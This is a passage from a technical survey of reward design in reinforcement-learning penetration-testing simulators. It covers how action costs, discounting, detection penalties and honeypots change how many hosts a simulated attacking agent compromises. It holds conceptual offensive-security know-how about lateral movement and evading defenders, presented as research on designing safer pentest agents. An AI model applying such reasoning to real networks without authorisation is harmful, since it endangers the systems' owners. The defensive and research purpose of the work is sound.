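| Scenario | Versions solved by Q-learning | Versions solved by A3C | Mean actions: Q-learning | Mean actions: A3C | Mean actions: Penbox | Fewest possible |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 24 | 24 | 12.4 | 17.4 | 17.5 | 9 |
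| B | 14 | 24 | 11.0 | 6.5 | 21.5 | 6 |
| C | 16 | 24 | 10.5 | 13.5 | 23.5 | 6 |

The averages for Q-learning cover only the versions it solved. The A3C figures are for agents trained on one scenario at a time, which compromised every machine that could be compromised in all 72 versions. This is direct evidence that agents can learn to spread fully when they are rewarded for it. It doesn't show how much of the spread the reward caused, because Becker and colleagues trained no comparable agents with a target-only reward.

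Results from their third algorithm, a deep Q-network, show that a high reward for every host doesn't guarantee that an agent will spread through the network. The algorithm could learn a single version of scenario A, but when Becker and colleagues trained it on two versions, none of 384 agents reached an acceptable reward. Nearly all settled at around −100, the score for 100 scans and no break-ins.

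Becker and colleagues warn that a badly chosen reward can lead an agent away from its purpose. They give the example of the boat-racing game CoastRunners, in which an agent collected items instead of finishing the race because the items earned it more reward. A per-host reward could similarly distract an agent meant to reach one target. In NASim this distraction is limited because each host gives its reward only once. The limit is two extra hosts in the running example and would be about 13 in Schwartz's networks.

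C-CyberBattleSim, the extension of Microsoft's CyberBattleSim, lets the researcher choose what the attacker is after. C-CyberBattleSim's *Threat Models and Reward Function* gives the reward for action a after observation o as

R(o, a) = Σ w_j B_j(o, a) − Σ u_k P_k(o, a)

The B terms are bonuses, the P terms are penalties, and w and u are their weights. The bonuses include the value of a newly owned node (CyberBattleSim's word for a host), a reward for privilege escalation and a reward for winning the episode. One of the penalties is an exploitation cost, based on a standard rating of how exploitable the flaw is. The threat model sets the priorities and the stopping rule:

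| Threat model | What the agent is after | The episode ends when |
|---|---|---|
| Control | ownership of as many nodes as possible | the agent has root on every node it can reach and control |
| Disruption | disabling as much of the network as possible | the agent has disrupted every reachable node that can be stopped |
| Discovery | a full view of the network and all its data | the agent has found every reachable node and extracted its data |

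Under the control model, the agent needs every node to win, because the episode continues until it has root on all of them. A node can therefore be worth taking even if its own bonus is smaller than its cost, as in the example with A2 and A3. Under the disruption model, an attacker that shuts down machines without gaining root on them might own very few nodes and still disable the whole network, so a count of compromised hosts would understate the damage.

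C-CyberBattleSim also penalizes unnecessary actions on a single node, such as attacking a node the agent already owns or scanning one it has already scanned. Breaking into a new node that gives no access to others triggers neither penalty, although the ordinary exploitation cost still applies. These conclusions about spread come from the formula and the stopping rules, as the documentation does not report how far trained agents spread.

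In the original CyberBattleSim, researchers can also set the goal as a share of the network to own, as in *Incorporating Deception into CyberBattleSim for Autonomous Defense*. This makes hosts interchangeable. In the running example, an attacker that has to own 60 per cent of the network needs three hosts and could stop at D, A1 and A2 without reaching T. At 80 per cent it needs four, one more than the shortest route to T requires. Here too, the effect on spread is inferred from the goal.

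### Very large rewards for one target

A designer who wants an agent to concentrate on one target might make that target worth far more than anything else. *NetForge RL* (Jankowski, 2026) describes a simulator that does this in some of its scenarios. The simulator trains attackers and defenders together on networks of 15 to 30 hosts. Each action reduces the reward in proportion to the energy it uses, and each scenario assigns weights to events such as gaining a higher level of access. In the two scenarios with industrial equipment, the attacker earns 10,000 for physically destroying a programmable logic controller, a small computer that runs machinery. In the other scenarios, this weight is zero.

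In a network without a defender, raising the target's value does not change the threshold for a surplus host. If T in the running example were worth 10,000, breaking into A2 would still reduce the return by 6.67 and open no new route. But that loss would be less than 0.1% of a return of nearly 10,000, so the learning algorithm would have very little reason to avoid A2.

When there is a defender, a large target value can make extra hosts worth taking. Suppose a defender cuts off each middle host with probability 1 per cent, independently, just before the agent uses it to reach T, and the agent then has no time to take another. An agent that holds only A1 keeps its route 99 per cent of the time. Adding A2 as a backup raises this to 99.99 per cent, a gain of 0.99 percentage points. If T is worth 100, the backup adds about 0.99 to the expected return but taking it reduces the return by 6.67,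 so the agent should not take A2. If T is worth 10,000, the backup adds about 99, so the agent should take it. A second backup, A3, would add only about 0.99, which is too little to justify taking it. In 99 per cent of episodes A1 survives, and the agent has broken into A2 without using it.

NetForge RL's defenders can isolate a host and cancel an exploit already in progress, so backup footholds could well be useful there. How useful would depend on how often the defender succeeds and on the reward weights for other events.

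The stopping rules differ in how much they encourage the attacker to compromise extra hosts. According to the project's description of NetForge RL, the scenario *ot_stuxnet* ends when the attacker destroys any one controller, so the attacker can take extra hosts only before then. The ransomware scenario ends when the attacker destroys a controller or has compromised every host in the corporate and secure zones, which makes nearly the whole network a target. The espionage scenario ends when the defender has isolated every infected host, so each additional foothold can prolong the attack and give the attacker more time to collect rewards, even if it gives access to nothing further.

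NetForge RL counts compromised hosts, but Jankowski reports the counts only for attackers without a learned policy. Against a rule-based defender, an attacker that scanned before exploiting and then moved between zones compromised an average of 2.3 hosts over 10 runs. A random attacker compromised almost none, and one that launched exploits without scanning compromised none because the simulator requires a scan first. These attackers behave the same way whatever the reward, so the counts cannot show the effect of the 10,000 reward.

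## Action costs, discounting and step limits

Compromising an extra host earns the agent that host's value but takes more actions. Researchers penalise those actions in three ways: they subtract a cost for each action, discount later rewards, or end the episode after a fixed number of steps. Any of these can make a detour to an extra host lower the agent's return. But all three depend on the number of actions the agent takes, not on the number of hosts it compromises, so they can also favour a route through more hosts if that route takes fewer actions.

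### What an action cost stands for

NASim's documentation requires only that an action's cost is not negative. The cost can represent money, time, network traffic or anything else the scenario's author chooses. Schwartz suggested time, skill, money and noise. In his experiments, he set the cost of every action to 1 because that had worked well in preliminary tests, not as an estimate of any real cost. This uniform cost did not reflect time, since an exploit took 12 to 20 times as long as a scan in his own measurements on virtual machines.

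In StochNASim, a scan costs 1, and an exploit or a privilege escalation costs 3. Simon and colleagues took these numbers from the original NASim benchmark for consistency with earlier work. They justify the higher cost of exploits by the computing effort, the risk of detection and the chance of disrupting a system. These are good reasons for an exploit to cost more than a scan, but they don't explain why it should cost three times as much.

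The ratio between the two costs mainly affects how an agent attacks a host. In StochNASim, an agent that guesses a host's configuration spends about 9 on wrong attempts, while one that scans first spends 3. If every action cost 1, as in Schwartz's experiments, the two methods would cost about the same and the agent would have little reason to scan first. The number of hosts it attacks depends more on how the total cost of breaking into a host compares with the host's value.

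Some designs penalise only mistakes. *Mind the Gap* (2024) bases its rewards on experts' subjective estimates: 1,000 for compromising the target host, 100 for gathering information about it, and −10 for an incorrect or illogical action. Its agent attacks a single host, so it cannot spread. On a network, the same scheme would not penalise an agent for breaking into hosts it did not need, provided it made no mistakes.

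### Discounting a delayed target

Suppose A2 in the running example is worth 8 and the agent already has root on D and A1. Without discounting, taking A2 before T earns 8 and costs 6.67, for a net gain of 1.33. With discounting, the detour also reduces the value of T, because the agent reaches it later.

If the agent repeats an action until it succeeds, the delay multiplies the value of everything that follows by an average of

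g = pγ / (1 − (1 − p)γ)

With p = 0.9 and γ = 0.99, g is 0.891/0.901, or about 0.989. The rest of the calculation has four steps:

1. The attack on T has an expected reward of 98.78 and an expected cost of 6.62, both discounted, so it is worth 92.16 if the agent starts now.
2. Gaining root on A2 first takes two successful actions, which multiply this value by g², or about 0.978. The delay therefore loses 92.16 × 0.022 ≈ 2.03.
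3. A2 itself contributes 7.90 after discounting and costs 6.62, a gain of 1.28.
4. The net effect of the detour is 1.28 − 2.03 = −0.75.

The agent should therefore leave A2 alone. If A2 were worth 10, its own contribution would be about 3.26, and the detour would still pay by about 1.2. The threshold is a value of about 8.8, and it rises quickly as the discount factor falls:

| Discount factor | Loss from delaying T | Value above which A2 pays |
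|---|---|---|
| 1 (no discounting) | 0 | 6.7 |
| 0.99 | 2.0 | 8.8 |
| 0.95 | 9.4 | 16.9 |
| 0.90 | 17.0 | 26.4 |
| 0.85 | 22.9 | 35.2 |

The loss from delay grows with the value of the target. If T is worth 10,000, breaking into a worthless A2 reduces the return by about 225, or 2.3 per cent, at a discount factor of 0.99, compared with less than 0.1 per cent without discounting. Discounting therefore still gives the agent a noticeable incentive to avoid surplus hosts when a very large target value makes the action costs negligible.

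Discounting can discourage a detour only if the detour delays a valuable reward. If the episode continued after T, the agent would then take the A2 worth 8.

A low discount factor also widens the gap between what an agent is trained to do and how researchers score it. Simon and colleagues tuned their StochNASim agents to maximise the average undiscounted reward. An agent that skips the host worth 8 scores 1.33 less on that measure than one that takes it, even though skipping it maximises the discounted return.

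Some researchers rely on discounting alone, as Yang and Liu did for one of their two simulators in *Behaviour-Diverse Automatic Penetration Testing* (2022). In the running example, removing the action costs and keeping a discount factor of 0.99 would lower the threshold from 8.8 to 2.2.

### Step limits

NASim counts an episode that reaches the step limit as a failure. The limit discourages a detour only if the extra actions create a real risk of running out of steps. In the running example, the shortest route needs six successful actions, and a route that includes A2 needs eight. The next table shows the chance of reaching T in time.

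| Step limit | Shortest route | Route that includes A2 | Expected loss when T is worth 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 96.2% | 43.0% | 53.1 |
| 10 | 99.8% | 93.0% | 6.9 |
| 12 | over 99.9% | 99.6% | 0.4 |

Without discounting, a 10-step limit is enough to remove the incentive to detour for an A2 worth 8. With a 12-step limit, the expected loss is smaller than the gain of 1.33, so the detour increases the expected return again. The range of useful limits is narrow, and a designer would need to know the length of the shortest route to find it.

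The limits in published experiments are much too loose to have this effect. Schwartz allowed 500 steps on networks of 16 machines. An agent that knew which exploits to use would have needed about 80 attempts on average to compromise all 16, even if every exploit had succeeded only 20 per cent of the time, the lowest of his default probabilities.

Simon and colleagues raised the step limit in StochNASim from 1,000 to 5,000 for networks of at most eight hosts. They chose this limit by running a random agent for 100,000 episodes, multiplying its average number of steps by ten and rounding up. They wanted to avoid making the problem artificially easier by ending episodes too early. Their better agents finished in 15 to 20 steps, so the limit had almost no effect on whether those agents had enough steps for another break-in.

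Some agents would also find it hard to account for a tight limit. Neither Schwartz nor Simon and colleagues include a step counter in the states they describe, so an agent that keeps no record of its past actions cannot tell how many steps remain. It therefore cannot save the detour for episodes in which its first exploits happened to succeed quickly.

### When the cheaper route takes more hosts

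If one reliable exploit with an action cost of 1 is enough to compromise a host, the total action cost is little more than 1, whether the host is a spare test machine or a payroll server. The total therefore doesn't reflect how much harm the break-in does.

The same weakness affects the choice of route. Suppose an attacker can get from the entry host to the target either through a single well-protected server, where an exploit succeeds with probability 0.2, or through three old workstations in a row, where each exploit succeeds with probability 0.8. Every attempt costs 1, and one success gives full control of the host, as in Schwartz's version of the simulator.

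| | Through the server | Through the workstations |
|---|---|---|
| Hosts compromised between entry and target | 1 | 3 |
| Average number of attempts, and total cost | 5 | 3.75 |
| Share of the target's value left after discounting at 0.99 | 95.2% | 96.3% |
| Chance of getting through within six steps | 73.8% | 98.3% |

Action costs, discounting and step limits all favour the route through the workstations. Raising the action cost strengthens this preference. If each attempt cost 10, the total action cost of that route would be lower by 12.5 instead of 1.25. The agent needs every workstation on the route it takes, so its needed share is 1.0, but its excess is 2.

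A penalty for each compromised host would reverse the choice of route. In NASim, a designer could add one by giving the server and each workstation a value of −1. The route through the server would then have a total cost of 6, and the route through the workstations a total cost of 6.75. The penalty would have to be larger if the routes differed more in the number of attempts.

### Costs that make the agent give up

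Raising the action cost discourages the agent from attacking surplus hosts, but it also reduces the net reward for attacking the necessary ones. In the running example, the shortest route to T takes 6.67 attempts on average. With an action cost of c per attempt, the expected cost of the whole attack is 6.67c, which exceeds the reward of 100 for T once c is above 15. If the agent can end the episode at will, as in NASimEmu, its best policy is then to stop immediately.

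If ordinary stepping stones are worth nothing, a uniform action cost cannot deter the agent from a surplus host worth more than 33.3 without also making it abandon the attack on T. The agent would abandon that attack at any c above 15, and at c = 15 breaking into one host costs 33.3, a third of the cost of the three-host route. If the route had ten equally difficult hosts, the action cost could deter the agent only from surplus hosts worth up to 10.

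In standard NASim, the agent cannot stop, so its alternative to attacking is to repeat the lowest-cost action until the step limit. If each scan costs 1, the limit is 1,000 steps and there is no discounting, scanning for a whole episode costs 1,000. An agent in the running example should therefore still attack T unless each attempt costs more than 165, because even a very costly attack ends the episode. With a discount factor of 0.99, the total cost of repeated scanning is only about 100, and the agent should give up if each attempt costs more than about 30. StochNASim has a do-nothing action, which would let an agent give up without penalty if the action's cost is zero.

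An agent can also learn to give up even when attacking would earn more reward. If it has seldom completed a break-in, it has mostly received penalties, and an exploit carries a larger penalty than a scan. This may be why most of Becker and colleagues' deep Q-network agents settled for scanning without breaking in, though the study did not test this by varying the penalties.

### Published evidence on action costs

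Koo, Moon and colleagues (2026), in *E-NASim*, describe a reward that combines the cost of each action with its impact. Their simulator, developed at South Korea's Electronics and Telecommunications Research Institute, extends NASim with a list of conditions for each attack. An attack succeeds whenever its conditions hold, so chance plays no part. The reward for a step is

R(s′, a, s) = R_step(a) + R_goal(s′) − cost(a)

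R_step is a fixed amount for the type of action, and R_goal is a reward for a useful change in the network. The paper gives these example values, all of which Koo and colleagues set by hand:

| Part of the reward | Example | Amount |
|---|---|---|
| R_step | scanning | 2 |
| R_step | stealing credentials or running code remotely | 5 to 13 |
| R_goal | compromising a host | 12 |
| R_goal | escalating privileges | 7 |
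| R_goal | reaching a sensitive asset | 13 |
| cost | scanning | 1 |
| cost | more intrusive actions | 3 to 5 |

With these values, the costs would do little to limit spread. A scan earns 1 more than it costs. An exploit that compromises a new host earns at least 12 after its cost, even with the lowest action reward and the highest cost.

Discounting is a stronger restraint in this design. Koo and colleagues used a discount factor of 0.9 in a small scenario and 0.85 in a larger one with six subnets and 40 attack techniques. At 0.85, an extra action before the rest of the attack reduces the remaining discounted return by 15 per cent. An extra host that earns 12 in one action therefore raises the total return only when the remaining return is below 80. At 0.9 the limit is 120. The trained agent's whole return in the small scenario was only about 112, so such a host would have raised the total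 at any point in the attack.

Discounting also limits a possible loophole, in which an agent scans indefinitely to collect reward. If the simulator gives R_step for repeating a scan, the agent gains 1 on every step. But delaying a final compromise worth 12 by one step reduces its discounted value by 1.2 at a discount factor of 0.9, and by 1.8 at 0.85, so finishing the attack is better.

The agents, which used a deep Q-network, learned short attacks. Episodes settled at about 17 steps in the small scenario and 10 in the larger one, far below the step limits of 1,000 and 2,000. For the larger scenario, Koo and colleagues summarise one attack in six actions, which compromise three hosts, each the starting point for the next. That attack contains no surplus hosts. They do not report how many hosts the agent compromised on average, so other episodes may have included surplus hosts.

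Koo and colleagues say the costs guide agents towards efficient attacks, but they did not train agents with different costs or none. Testing the claim would take an ablation that changes or removes only the action cost, and none of the studies described in this section ran one. In StochNASim, Simon and colleagues instead kept the costs fixed and changed how the agents remembered earlier observations. The results included both the agent that scanned and the one that guessed, so an action cost doesn't determine an agent's behaviour on its own, even when the cost of guessing should make scanning worthwhile.

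*Bounty Hunter* (Hackländer-Jansen, Uetz and Henze, 2025) varied part of a reward, though its attacker is a planner and does not learn. The attacker works out which actions could lead to a goal and chooses among them at random, favouring those with higher expected rewards. The average attack took 15.58 or 5.16 actions, depending on the reward value assigned to the goal. Reward values can therefore greatly change how many other actions an attacker takes on the way to its goal. The figures count actions rather than hosts, so they are not direct evidence about spread.

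A comparable test with a trained agent could be small. In the running example without discounting, raising the cost of an attempt from 3 to 4 raises the cost of a break-in from 6.67 to 8.89. An agent should therefore take an A2 worth 8 if trained with an attempt cost of 3, but not if trained with a cost of 4.

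## Penalties for detection and for touching decoys

An ordinary action cost is the same whichever host the agent attacks. Real intruders run a greater risk on some hosts than on others, because defenders watch certain machines closely and set up others as traps. Designers have put this risk into the reward in three ways:

- A noise charge subtracts a fixed amount each time the agent takes a conspicuous action. The amount can depend on the host as well as the action.
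- A detection loss subtracts an amount L when a simulated defender notices the agent, which happens with some probability q at each attempt. The defender may also end the attack or take a host back.
- A negative host value subtracts an amount once, when the agent compromises a particular host. The usual example is a honeypot, a decoy machine that exists only to attract and expose intruders.

If an alarm does nothing except subtract L, the agent loses qL per attempt on average, and the best undiscounted policy is the same as under a noise charge of qL. But the alarm penalty can be harder to learn from. Suppose each attempt on a watched host has a 5 per cent chance of raising an alarm, and each alarm subtracts 100. In the running example, an agent gains root on such a host without raising an alarm in about 89 per cent of episodes, so it may need many episodes to learn that the host is risky,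 whereas a noise charge of 5 would appear at every attempt.

### Being unseen and staying on task

A detection penalty discourages surplus break-ins only where the defender is watching. Suppose the agent already has root on D and A1, A2 is worth 10, and each alarm subtracts 50. If the defender watches A2, breaking in subtracts 12.2 on average, which is more than A2 is worth, so the agent should leave it alone. If nobody watches A2, breaking in subtracts 6.67 on average, so the agent gains 3.33 by taking it, no matter how large the alarm penalty is.

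The penalty can also lengthen the agent's route. Suppose that ordinary hosts again earn no reward, and that the defender watches all three A hosts but not the longer route from D to T through B1 and B2. These two hosts are as hard to compromise as the others.

| Penalty per alarm | Return through A1 | Return through B1 and B2 | Hosts on the better route |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 80.0 | 73.3 | 3 |
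| 50 | 74.4 | 73.3 | 3 |
| 100 | 68.9 | 73.3 | 4 |

The better route changes at a penalty of 60, so a designer who raised the penalty from 50 to 100 to make the agent more cautious would instead make it break into more hosts.

When two hosts, A1 and A2, are equally useful, even a tiny penalty decides between them. If the defender watches A1 but not A2, the agent should go through A2. But if the client has authorised only A1, the penalty gives the agent an incentive to leave its scope, and a separate limit would have to prevent that.

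An alarm that ends the episode works much like discounting. If every attempt carries a 1 per cent chance of ejection, later rewards shrink as they would with a discount factor of 0.99, and A2 is again worth taking only above about 8.8. If nobody monitors A2, the detour adds no risk of ejection, and the threshold goes back to 6.7.

A detection penalty might also change how an agent scans without changing which hosts it attacks. *Hierarchical Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning for Cyber Network Defense* (2024) compares scripted attackers in the fourth CAGE challenge. One scan takes a single step and has a 75 per cent chance of detection, while a quieter one takes three steps and has a 25 per cent chance. The attacker that always used the quieter scan threatened the defenders less because it was slower. The script fixed its choice of scan, so the result doesn't show how a trained agent would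 respond to a penalty.

### Measured effects on the route

Three related studies by researchers at Virginia Tech and the consulting firm Deloitte measured how penalties change trained agents' routes. *Exposing Surveillance Detection Routes via Reinforcement Learning, Attack Graphs, and Cyber Terrain* (Huang, Cody and colleagues, 2022) is the most relevant to spread. In it, a surveillance detection route is a path along which an intruder gathers information about a target while avoiding defences. The agent starts with a foothold on one host and earns a reward of 100 for finding every service on the target, plus 1 for each service it finds anywhere.

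The noise penalty in this study depends on the services a host runs, since an experienced attacker can guess from them how well defended the host is. The agent loses 6 for an exploit on a host with authentication services, 4 on one with data services and 2 on any other host. The penalty for a scan is 1 smaller in each case. Huang and colleagues multiplied all these penalties by a scale factor and trained agents at several values of that factor.

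| Scale factor | Services explored, target (3, 1) | Hosts, target (3, 1) | Hosts, target (8, 2) | Hosts, target (9, 2) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 207 | 6 | 6 | 6 |
| 3 | 166 | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| 5 | 102 | 2 | 4 | 3 |
| 11 | 72 | 2 | 3 | 2 |

The number of hosts fell for every target, and Huang and colleagues remark that the agents with low penalties explored several networks unnecessarily. But the penalty may not explain the whole fall, because the scale factor also changes the agent's goals. In a warm-up phase before training, any host that yields a positive reward when scanned can become an additional goal worth 100, with at most one such host per subnet. Scanning a host with four services, all in the lowest penalty class, earns 4 for revealing them. At a scale of 1 the scan also loses 1, so the host can become a goal, but at a scale of 5 it loses 5 and the host is excluded. The agents with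 low penalties therefore had more goals as well as less reason for caution.

The host counts are also uncertain. The table is labelled as hosts explored, but the text discusses hosts the agent controlled. For target (3, 1) at a scale of 3, the text describes an agent that took two high-penalty hosts when one would have been enough, but the table lists only one.

*Discovering Exfiltration Paths Using Reinforcement Learning with Attack Graphs* (Cody, Rahman and colleagues, 2022) applies the same penalties to an agent that has to get stolen data out of a network of 26 hosts. The agent receives a reward of 100 for gaining root on any of three hosts connected to the internet. With the penalties scaled by 0.7, 1.0 and 1.3, the agent's best episode took 12, 11 and 5 steps, but the best path always had three hosts, including the starting host. The reported path is the shortest one that can be traced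 through the agent's actions, so it leaves out any break-ins on hosts off that path. The five-step episode had little room for these, but the longer ones could have contained a few.

In the earliest of the three studies, a penalty for firewalls made the agent's route longer. *Using Cyber Terrain in Reinforcement Learning for Penetration Testing* (Gangupantulu, Cody and colleagues, 2021) treated firewalls as obstacles, as a military planner treats terrain. On a network of 122 hosts, it subtracted between 0.4 and 1.6 from the reward where there was a firewall, depending on the service the firewall blocked. This lengthened the trained agent's path from 62 hops to 91. Making actions at firewalls less likely to succeed, without changing the reward, lengthened the path from 62 hops to 85.

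These hops are steps in an attack graph, whose nodes are either machines or ways of getting from one machine to another, so the number of hops can't be converted into a number of hosts. The agent also collects small rewards as it approaches the target, and a longer path can collect more of them. With the original reward, the 85-hop path earned a total of 237, against 221 for the 62-hop path in the network without obstacles. Some of the additional hops may therefore have earned at least as much reward as they lost.

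The difference between Huang's results and those of Gangupantulu and colleagues is consistent with the arithmetic in the running example. Huang's design penalizes every scan and exploit wherever the agent goes, so the surest way to reduce the total penalty is to do less. Gangupantulu and colleagues apply the penalty only at firewalls, and the agent can avoid it by taking a longer route.

### Defenders that respond

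In DYNAS, Hassan and colleagues' extension of NASimEmu, each host has its own detection level, which accumulates over the attack. An action on a new host doesn't raise the levels of the others. The agent can observe each host's level and the threshold for an alert. The simulated defender can respond by isolating a host, patching it or monitoring it more closely, and the response also affects the agent's reward.

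Hassan and colleagues argue that a penalty the agent can't connect to anything it observes makes stealth unlearnable. That claim seems too strong for a fixed network, where an agent could learn from its average returns which hosts are risky. It is more plausible in DYNAS, which redraws much of the network for every episode. An agent there might still learn to take fewer actions everywhere, but it couldn't tell which hosts to avoid.

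They also found that the timing of the penalties matters. With the defences active from the start of training, the three baseline designs had negative average returns in all 12 combinations of design and scenario. When they introduced the defences in stages, the baselines and their own design had positive average returns in all 16 combinations. They suggest that an untrained agent accumulates penalties before it reaches any target, which favours ending the episode early over exploring. But they activated the detection system at the same time as scan errors, service outages and timeouts, so the experiment can't isolate the effect of the detection penalty.

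C-CyberBattleSim has no penalty for being detected. Its reward includes a bonus for defence evasion and penalties for actions that firewalls block. An agent could therefore earn the evasion bonus without any evidence that a defender was watching.

A defender can also influence an agent without a penalty. Schwartz, Kurniawati and El-Mahassni (2020), in *POMDP + Information-Decay*, put the defender into the transition probabilities, so that what the agent knows about the network gradually goes out of date. Their decay factor d is the chance, at each step, that the defender changes any given property of the network the agent is not acting on at that moment. If a property has k possible values, then

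P(unchanged) = 1 − d

P(changed to one particular other value) = d / (k − 1)

At d = 0.05, a foothold has about a 60 per cent chance of remaining untouched for ten steps. The risk of removal could reduce spread, because a detour gives the defender time to remove the footholds the agent already has. It could also increase spread by making a backup foothold worth acquiring.

Schwartz and colleagues could not observe either effect because their two scenarios had only one and two machines. Their planners computed a policy from a model of the network. Performance was fairly steady for decay factors up to about 0.45. Above that, the agents became too conservative and repeated many actions. At 0.7 or more, some agents in the one-machine scenario kept repeating the same few actions and never gained control when the machine was not vulnerable to those actions.

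### Hosts with a negative value

NASim's documentation suggests giving a honeypot a negative value. In a fixed network, an agent can learn by trial and error which host to avoid. If A1 in the running example is worth −100, the agent should use A2 or A3, which doesn't reduce its return. If all three hosts are worth −10 each, the agent should take the longer route through B1 and B2 when it is available, because that route returns 73.3 and the shorter one returns 70.

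When the network changes between episodes, the agent has to recognise the decoy from what it can observe. If NASim's penalty, like a target's value, applies only when the agent gains root, the agent can break in as a user, see the negative value and stop. It loses only the 3.33 for the exploit, although a real honeypot would already have raised the alarm.

Schwartz and colleagues say that a suitable penalty will keep an agent away from honeypots as long as the agent has some chance of identifying them. An unrecognisable decoy can still affect spread, because the agent has to treat every similar host as a possible trap. Suppose A2 is worth 10 if it is real and −100 if it is a decoy, and the agent can't tell which. Breaking in is then worthwhile only if the chance of a decoy is below 3 per cent. A few decoys could therefore deter an agent from many surplus hosts, provided it had met decoys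 in training.

The same decoys would be less effective at deterring the agent from attacking hosts it needs. Suppose one of the three A hosts, chosen at random in each episode, is a decoy that is worth −100 and gives no access to other hosts. The agent has to use one of the A hosts to reach T, and its expected return is still 44.4, so it should attack even though it will compromise the decoy first in a third of episodes.

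The penalty for touching a decoy has to be scaled to the rewards for real hosts. In *Incorporating Deception into CyberBattleSim for Autonomous Defense*, attackers earn 1,000 for each real node they control and lose 100 the first time they touch a decoy. Leaving aside the smaller rewards and penalties, an attacker that can't tell decoys from real nodes should try every node unless more than about 91 per cent are decoys. The study placed up to nine decoys, copies of real nodes, in a network of nine real nodes. Some were honeypots, which the attacker could take over but which held only false leads, and the others could not be taken over.

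| Attacker | Wins with simple decoys | Wins with honeypots |
|---|---|---|
| Tabular Q-learning | 65% | 27% |
| Deep Q-learning | 59% | 19% |
| Random choice | 59% | 19% |

To win, the attacker had to take control of the whole real network. The deep Q-learning agent did no better than random choice, and attackers spent a larger share of their actions on decoys as the number of decoys grew. They evidently did not learn from the penalty to avoid decoys. The study did not vary the size of the penalty, so a larger one might have worked better. The learning agents also kept taking random actions at least 10 per cent of the time.

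*Evaluating Deception and Moving Target Defense with Network Attack Simulation* (Reti, Elzer and colleagues, 2023) studies honeypots in NASim with three hand-written attackers instead of trained agents. One scans the whole network before attacking, one scans and attacks a host at a time, and one attacks without scanning hosts. The scenarios assign 1,000 to each of three targets, −1,000 to a honeypot and 1 to an ordinary host, but these values don't influence the attackers, which follow fixed rules. A run ends as a loss when an attacker gains user or root access to a honeypot, which closes the gap that NASim's standard penalty may leave.

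In a network of ten ordinary hosts, adding two honeypots reduced the win rate of the attacker that takes one host at a time from 77 to 34 per cent. In a separate comparison, its win rate fell from 82 to 55 per cent when it needed only one of three targets, and from 41 to 5 per cent when it needed all three. Chance explains most of this, because an attacker that takes hosts in random order has a 60 per cent chance of reaching one of three targets before either of two honeypots, and a 10 per cent chance of reaching all three first. Multiplying the win rates without honeypots by these chances gives about 49 and 4 per cent.

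Reti and colleagues also tested moving-target defence, which changes the hosts' addresses at intervals so that the attacker no longer knows which ones it has already exploited. With changes every 25 time steps, the attacker that scans everything first never won, because the addresses changed before it began to attack. Some of the other win rates for this defence contradict each other. The study measures how well the defences work but doesn't report how many hosts the attackers compromised.

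## Searching a network the agent cannot see

An agent that can't tell which host is the target has a reason to break into hosts even if only the target earns it a reward, because each break-in either finds the target or rules out one place it might be. Being unable to tell decoys from real hosts, by contrast, gives an agent a reason to leave hosts alone.

### What information is worth

The value of a piece of information is the difference it makes to the agent's expected return:

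value of information = (expected return if the agent learns it before acting) − (expected return if it does not)

Suppose the target is worth 100 and is equally likely to be any of ten hosts in one subnet. The agent can already reach all ten, but it recognises the target only after gaining user access, as in current versions of NASim. Each exploit or privilege escalation reduces the return by 3.33 on average, as in the running example. An agent that knew the target's location would break in, escalate to root and end with a return of 93.3. Without that knowledge, the agent has to try the hosts one by one. It enters 5.5 of them on average, escalates only on the target and ends with 78.3, so knowing the location is worth 15.

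A scan can supply part of this information for a smaller penalty. In the scenarios that Janisch and colleagues built for NASimEmu, every target runs the MySQL database, and so do some ordinary hosts. Suppose a third of the ordinary hosts run it and each scan subtracts 1 from the reward. An agent that scans each host first and attacks only those with MySQL scans about 5.5 hosts and enters 2.5. Its expected return rises from 78.3 to about 82.8, and the average number of ordinary hosts it searches falls from 4.5 to 1.5. If more than about 63 per cent of ordinary hosts ran MySQL, scanning would rule out too few of them to offset its penalty, and the agent would do better to attack without scanning.

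Entering a host that has a probability ρ of being the target is worthwhile on its own when ρ × (100 − 3.33) > 3.33, or ρ is above 3.4 per cent. Starting a search can be worthwhile at a lower probability, because each failure makes the remaining hosts more likely to be the target. An agent that is free to give up should start searching a subnet of 56 hosts for a single target, although the first host has less than a 2 per cent chance of being it.

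The view of penetration testing as a problem of acting on incomplete information goes back at least to *POMDPs Make Better Hackers* (2012), by Carlos Sarraute, Olivier Buffet and Jörg Hoffmann. NASim's network generator relies heavily on that paper and one other, according to the simulator's *Scenario Generation Explanation*. In their StochNASim study, Simon and colleagues cite a 2013 paper by the same three researchers for the objection that a fully visible network oversimplifies a task in which gathering information is central. In a POMDP, neither a scan nor a break-in needs a reward of its own. The best policy includes either action whenever its result improves later choices enough to outweigh the action's penalty.

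### How many hosts a search takes

If the target is equally likely to be any of n hosts, it is equally likely to be the first one the agent enters, the second, and so on up to the last. The expected number of hosts entered is

(1 + 2 + … + n) / n = (n + 1) / 2

One of these is the target, so (n − 1)/2 are searched hosts. With k targets, an agent that has to find them all enters

k(n + 1) / (k + 1)

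hosts on average. In the order in which the agent tries the hosts, the k targets divide the others into k + 1 groups of the same average size, and the agent escapes only the last group.

| Hosts that could be targets | Entered to find one target | Entered to find both of two targets | Entered to be sure of finding every target when the number is unknown |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
| 10 | 5.5 | 7.3 | 10 |
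| 20 | 10.5 | 14 | 20 |
| 40 | 20.5 | 27.3 | 40 |

No strategy can improve on these averages unless the agent gets a clue from outside the hosts. A count of hosts with root access would not measure the search at all, because the agent escalates privileges only on the targets.

### Seeing further takes a foothold

In that example the agent could see all the hosts from the start. Usually it must discover them by running a subnet scan from a host it has already compromised. The simulators differ in how much access the scan requires. According to NASim's *Actions*, user access is enough by default, and in one logged NASimEmu run an agent scanned from a host where it had only user access. StochNASim requires root access.

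With the running example's costs, scanning the network from a new host reduces the return by 4.33 under NASim's default rule and by 7.67 under StochNASim's. StochNASim's stricter rule makes the agent take full control of hosts it might otherwise have entered only as a user, but doesn't force it to enter more hosts.

Under either rule, an agent must compromise a host in a subnet before it can see past that subnet. If D leads to three subnets and only one leads on to the target, an agent that can't tell them apart has to compromise two hosts on average, and three at worst, before a scan reveals the route.

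Scanning from a second host in the same subnet usually reveals nothing more, so an agent rarely needs to compromise one just to scan again.

### Bonuses for discovery

StochNASim and NASimJax also reward discovery directly. In both, the reward for a successful subnet scan is

r_t = −cost(a_t) + V_d × n_dh

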